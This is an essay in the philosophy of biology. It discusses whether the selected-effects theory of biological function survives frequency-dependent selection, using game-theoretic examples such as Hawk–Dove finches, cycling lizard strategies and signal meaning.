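He starts from adaptation, because a trait's selected-effect functions are supposed to be the effects for which it is an adaptation. When a trait's fitness doesn't depend on what others do, an adaptation is the fittest of the available variants. When its fitness does depend on others, Okasha counts them as part of the individual's environment, so an adaptation is a best response. At a stable equilibrium every individual plays a best response. With three black-heads to every red-head, neither kind of finch could do better by being the other. Both are therefore well adapted in this sense, and we can reasonably ask what their hormone levels are for.

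Okasha then denies that a function has to be the whole explanation of a trait. Gills are for breathing under water, but a full account of why fish have gills would also cover the ancestral population, the genes involved, the available alternatives and how fit each was. For the finches, a full account would also include frequency dependence, which he doesn't regard as a difference in kind.

Christie and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They say that if a function only has to be relevant to why a trait exists, rival theories qualify too. The organisational theory, for example, defines a trait's function as its role in keeping a living system going, and that role is surely relevant to why the trait exists. They add that even making noise might count as a function of the heart, since stethoscopes have saved many lives. The stethoscope example is weak, because the four conditions still exclude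 it. There was never a population in which people with silent hearts died for lack of a diagnosis. The point about rival theories is stronger, and Okasha answers it by saying that the theory's main purpose is to make claims about function objective. This requires that we could in principle work out a trait's function from its full history, but it doesn't require the reverse.

Finally, he argues that selection can give a trait a function by maintaining it, even if the trait never spread. This argument covers the red-heads that only declined. When exactly one-quarter of the population is red-headed, neither type has an advantage, so selection does not act. But if chance reduces the red-heads to 20%, they earn 1 on average against the black-heads' 0.8, and they recover because they win nest holes. Such chance changes happen constantly in real populations, so these red-heads would soon have a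 history of selection for winning nest holes.

### Why should only the helpful effects count?

Several other philosophers replied that a function was never meant to be a complete explanation. Dewey, in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, accepts this but thinks a version of the objection survives. When flies evolve, stripes sometimes deter them and sometimes attract them, and both effects help explain how common stripes are. What justifies calling only one of them the function?

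One answer is that only a helpful effect could recognisably be a function. Dewey credits Kingsbury with the clearest statement of this answer, but objects that it gets the argument backwards. Selected effects were supposed to get their special status by explaining why traits exist, so defenders of the selected-effects account can't now accept only the explanations that look like functions.

Neander gives another answer. Biologists can't study everything a trait might do. Working organs are much alike within a species, while broken ones differ in countless ways, so a general theory of an organ has to concentrate on its function. Dewey replies that this assumes selected effects deserve to be singled out. She agrees with Christie and colleagues that they deserve it only if selection always pushes the same way, which it usually doesn't.

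The finches suggest a better answer. A red-head's aggression has a helpful effect, winning nest holes from black-heads, and a harmful one, costly fights with other red-heads. We can remove each in turn from the Hawk–Dove game and see where the population settles:

| | Hawk gets from a Dove | Hawk gets from a Hawk | Share of Hawks at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both effects | 2 | −3 | 25% |
| No gain from winning | 1 | −3 | 0% |
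| No loss from fighting | 2 | 1 | 100% |

Winning explains why Hawks exist at all, and fighting explains only why they aren't more common. Asking why a trait exists therefore gives us a reason to single out its helpful effect without first assuming that this effect is its function. Red-heads may still need black-heads to survive, but the presence of black-heads isn't an effect of aggression, so it can't be the function of aggression.

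Justin Garson takes a similar view of what functions explain. He holds that a trait's function helps explain why the trait is present in a population at all, but need not explain why it is common. For example, selection maintains three kinds of male in the ruff, a wading bird. One kind, the faeder, resembles a female and makes up only about 1% of males, but Garson holds that its unusual features still have functions.

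Garson defines a function as an activity that caused a trait to reproduce, or simply to last, better than others in a population. Including traits that simply last lets the definition cover things like neurons, which don't have offspring but do outlast one another because of what they do. It could also give functions to hard pebbles, which outlast soft ones on a beach. Garson's later version avoids this by requiring that the members of a population affect each other's prospects through their use of shared resources. Finches affect each other this way through their use of nest holes, but pebbles don't. In this version, traits can have functions only if individuals interact, and the same interaction makes the finches' success depend on their numbers.

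### Compared with which alternative?

In his reply, *Selected Effects and Comparative Propensities*, Zachary Gabor suggests that the trouble with the finches comes from comparing red-heads with the wrong birds. To say that a trait exists because of something it does is to say that it did this better than some alternative. But red-heads haven't lasted by being better than black-heads at throwing other birds out of nest holes, because black-heads don't rely on doing that. If the red-heads' hormone levels are for defeating rivals, that is because red-heads with those levels did better than other aggressive birds that were worse at it.

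Comparing red-heads with each other gives the function a steadier basis. A red-head that was poor at driving out black-heads would do worse than other red-heads whenever there were black-heads to drive out, whether red-heads as a whole were spreading, declining or at equilibrium. But a biologist then needs evidence that such inferior red-heads existed.

The comparison doesn't help with the zebras, though. Once most flies specialise on striped coats, a zebra with faint stripes gets fewer bites than one with bold stripes, so selection among striped zebras reverses too. At those times the stripes don't even perform their supposed function of reducing bites.

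### Animals that inherit a probability

Okasha thinks that Christie and colleagues missed a harder version of the Hawk–Dove game, in which all the animals are alike and each attacks at random in a quarter of its contests. Every animal plays a best response, so on his view something should have a function, but it isn't obvious what. Attacking is the natural candidate, because it wins the whole prize if the opponent retreats. But the animals inherit only a probability of attacking, so an animal that attacks today might descend from ancestors that only ever retreated. If a trait's function has to be something it did in the animal's own ancestors, this attack has no function.

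That is only a theoretical worry over a long line of ancestors. If each animal has one parent and one contest in its life, about 6% of animals have no attack among their last ten ancestors. For the last 100 ancestors, the chance is less than one in a trillion. So this example is mainly a problem for definitions that count only recent selection.

Okasha's other example is harder to dismiss. In some species of the water flea *Daphnia*, the young grow teeth on the back of the neck when exposed to chemicals from predators. These teeth clearly have a function, because they make the young less likely to be eaten. But a water flea might be the first in its line to meet those chemicals and grow the teeth, so none of its direct ancestors would have benefited from them. Okasha proposes that a trait's function should be the effect for which selection favoured it in the ancestral population, not only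 in the individual's direct ancestors. This repair seems reasonable, and it also covers the animal that attacks, because other members of the ancestral population gained by attacking.

In *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, Shea (2022) describes a case where something like the inherited probability has a function of its own. Suppose that droughts strike at random in half of all years and kill every seedling, while in a good year each seedling leaves four seeds. A type of plant whose seeds all germinate in their first spring multiplies by four in good years but dies out in the first drought. If half of the seeds in the soil germinate each spring and the rest wait, the type multiplies by 2.5 in a good year and by 0.5 in a drought, so it grows by a quarter over one good year and one drought.

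Christie and colleagues use such plants to argue against Millikan, who explains how a trait performs its function by describing the conditions in which it succeeded. They object that neither the good years nor the droughts alone explain why some seeds wait. Shea replies that the explanation depends on which trait we ask about. A seed that germinates in its first spring has the function of germinating then, and it succeeds if the year is good. The parent's tendency to produce some seeds that germinate at once and some that wait has the function of producing that mixture, and it has succeeded because there were both good years and droughts.

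A one-quarter probability of attacking, by contrast, does better than other probabilities only in the rare contests with mutants, so Okasha is probably right that in this game the function belongs to the act rather than to the probability.

### Do strategies in a cycle have functions?

Okasha's defence covers only populations that settle, and he concedes that the theory faces a real difficulty with those that don't. His example is the side-blotched lizard, treated as an endless game of Rock–Paper–Scissors. (The real lizards might settle in a constant environment, but the question is the same for any population that keeps cycling.)

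At any moment, most of the males in such a cycle use a strategy that isn't a best response. Okasha concludes that selection is working against most of them, and that it would be a mistake to ask what each strategy is for. Under the selected-effect theory, however, each strategy has a function, because one of its effects made it spread in some seasons. Orange males, for example, gained territories with many females. Okasha adds that when orange is becoming rarer, the harm that the strategy does to its users, not the benefit, explains its current frequency. He makes a similar complaint about populations that evolve to a fitness minimum.

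Okasha rejects the idea that a trait must be advantageous now as well as in the past to have a function, because the strategies would then keep gaining and losing their functions as the population cycled.

He has a point, because when biologists say that orange males' aggression is for gaining territories, we tend to assume that it suits the males' situation, and it doesn't when they are surrounded by yellow males. But he infers too quickly that a strategy is selected against if it is not a best response. Suppose that 40% of a population play Rock, 25% Paper and 35% Scissors, with wins and losses both worth 1. Rock earns 0.10, Paper 0.05 and Scissors −0.15. Only Rock is a best response, but Paper also earns more than the average of 0, so it is spreading too. Selection therefore currently favours the strategies of 65% of the population.

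Shea thinks that strategies in a cycle can have functions. Orange males exist today because past orange males outcompeted blue ones, even though they lost to yellow ones. If outcompeting blue males is what keeps orange from disappearing, it may do so throughout the cycle, in which case it can be the strategy's function throughout. He doesn't extend this to populations that change chaotically or change without returning to an earlier state.

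Gabor's kind of comparison supports Shea here. A rare, defective kind of Rock player might lose to Paper as usual but only tie with Scissors. An ordinary Rock player earns *s* − *p* and a defective one earns −*p*, where *s* and *p* are the shares of Scissors and Paper. The defective kind therefore does worse by *s* throughout the cycle, even when Rock as a whole is declining. Over one small loop around the even mixture, ordinary Rock returns to its starting share, while the defective kind shrinks to about 3% of its own. So selection constantly favours Rock players that beat Scissors over those that don't.

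*Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz 1999) requires present usefulness without making functions appear and disappear. It proposes that a trait's function is an effect that selection favoured at some time, perhaps long ago, and that has recently helped the trait's bearers to survive and reproduce. The trait doesn't have to beat its rivals. Taking females from blue males helps an orange male whenever there are blue males around, even in years when he would have done better as a yellow one.

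Denying functions to the strategies also makes malfunctions hard to explain. Suppose an orange male's hormones fail to make him aggressive, so he never holds a territory. We would normally say that something has gone wrong with him, but it is hard to see what has gone wrong if orange males' aggression has no function while the population is cycling.

For these reasons the selected-effect theory seems to be right about the lizards, but its defenders then have to accept that a trait can have a function in animals that are mostly not playing a best response. John Matthewson offers a possible compromise in *Does proper function come in degrees?* (2020). He notes that selection on a trait strengthens and weakens over time, whereas philosophers usually treat functions as all or nothing. If functions came in degrees, a strategy in a cycle could have a function to a greater degree at some times than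 at others.

### What does a signal mean?

The dispute matters most to philosophers who use functions to explain meaning. They hold, roughly, that an alarm call means "leopard" because of what such calls did in the past. Millikan developed her theory of functions mainly to explain meaning.

Christie and colleagues think the theory does worst when a trait's advantage depends on how common it is. Calling is useless unless others respond, and responding is useless unless the calls carry information, so the value of each behaviour depends on how common the other is. They find that the theory works best when one side can't adapt. For example, one species of orchid looks and smells like a female wasp, and male wasps keep trying to mate with it because they can't easily give up responding to females. The function of the scent is clear, but deception is an awkward model for communication in general.

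Okasha replies that once two sides communicate perfectly, each is playing a best response to the other and the functions are easy to state. Among the monkeys described earlier, the function of giving call A when there is a leopard is to make the listener climb a tree. If a population gets stuck with calls that carry little or no information, he thinks those calls mostly don't mean anything, so a theory of meaning doesn't need to give them functions.

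Shea argues that a theory of meaning needs only the occasions on which a behaviour helped and what was true on those occasions, not the full explanation of why the behaviour evolved. He therefore separates a trait's function from its success condition. The function of a red-headed finch's aggression is to get a good nest hole, and its success condition is that the bird guarding the hole will give way.

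Suppose, as Shea does, that some state in a red-head's brain responds to other finches and leads it to attack them at nest holes. Attacks helped only against black-heads, so on his account the state represents a finch that will give way. If red-heads attack whichever finch they meet, they misrepresent their opponent about a quarter of the time. This result is acceptable, though it may sound odd, because a theory of meaning has to allow for mistakes, and attacking harms the bird on these occasions.

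Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao also developed a way to give a signal a mixed meaning. Their method applies to the monkeys that use call A for both leopards and eagles. If the two predators are equally common, and two thirds of listeners climb a tree while one third hide in a bush, two thirds of the successful responses involve leopards. The call would then mean "leopard" with a weight of 2/3 and "eagle" with a weight of 1/3. Shea can therefore find meaning at some equilibria where Okasha doubts that there is any.

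Shea is more cautious about populations that are not at equilibrium. Jonathan Birch had suggested that a signal means whatever it would convey at the nearest equilibrium that the population is evolving towards and where signals are informative. Shea objects that accidents can change where a population is heading, but not its past.

Dewey isn't persuaded that any of this answers her question. Even if theories of meaning have to single out helpful effects, that would justify doing so only for the few traits that involve representations, which a zebra's stripes don't.

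Matthewson and Lean (2022) introduce eight replies in *Function, explanation, and other biological concerns*. Christie and colleagues answered them in *Let's Get to Work* and identified clear themes that the replies share. The title recalls their original article, which challenged defenders of the theory to work through how selection operates and perhaps restate the theory in quantitative terms. The defenders have the stronger argument about complete explanations. But most of them have argued from verbal descriptions of the examples, and seeing why the finches are a much easier case than the zebras requires some arithmetic.

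### When a function and an equilibrium come apart

A trait can keep its function after the equilibrium changes. Suppose conservationists put up so many nest boxes for the finches that winning a nest hole is worth only 0.4 instead of 2, while injuries still cost 8. The equilibrium share of Hawks is the value of the prize divided by the cost of an injury, so it drops immediately from 25% to 5%. But a quarter of the birds are still red-headed. They earn −0.65 on average, against 0.15 for black-heads, so each of them would do better as a black-head. The function of their aggression is still to win nest holes, because the boxes don't change why it evolved. It is therefore correct to say that red-heads evolved to fight for nest holes, but it doesn't follow that fighting is now their best response.

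An equilibrium can also exist before there is any function. Suppose a storm carries a few birds to an island, and all of them happen to inherit a tendency to pass oncoming birds on the right. On the mainland, birds rarely met in flight, so the side made no difference. On the crowded island, two birds collide unless both pass on the same side. Passing on the right is therefore a strict best response from the first day. But selection has never favoured it over anything, because no island bird passes on the left. So on the selected-effect theory, avoiding collisions is not yet the tendency's function.

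Many generations later, a few mutant birds pass on the left, collide with the others and die out. If selection can give a trait a function by maintaining it, passing on the right now has the function of avoiding collisions, although the other birds behave as they did before and the equilibrium is the same.

In other cases selection does maintain a trait that is useful in one way, but because of a different effect. Schwartz imagines a mutation that makes a bird's feathers worse both for flying and for keeping it warm. If the mutants die of cold before they fly, selection has recently favoured the normal feathers for warmth alone, however much they help the bird to fly. Something similar may happen with the gene *Syk* in mice. Biologists who removed it to study its role in the immune system found that most of the mice died before birth or just after, apparently because their blood vessels hadn't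 developed properly. The gene may be useful to the immune system without selection maintaining it for that reason. Because of such cases, Schwartz lets selection from the distant past count towards a trait's function, as long as the effect is still useful.

The sharpest disagreement is about new traits, which have no history of selection. Suppose one finch hatches with a mutation that lets it digest a seed no other finch can eat. Dong and Piccinini define a function by its contribution to an organism's goals, and they think new traits like this one clearly have functions. In *Selection is Inescapable*, Hundertmark and colleagues argue that a trait has no function until selection has favoured it, but that new traits are usually small modifications of old ones, which already had functions. *Rethinking Functions* maintains that defining functions by goals still handles new traits better. Game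 theorists can analyse the finch without settling this dispute. Eating the new seeds is a best response from the day the finch hatches if the finch does better by eating them than by leaving them alone.
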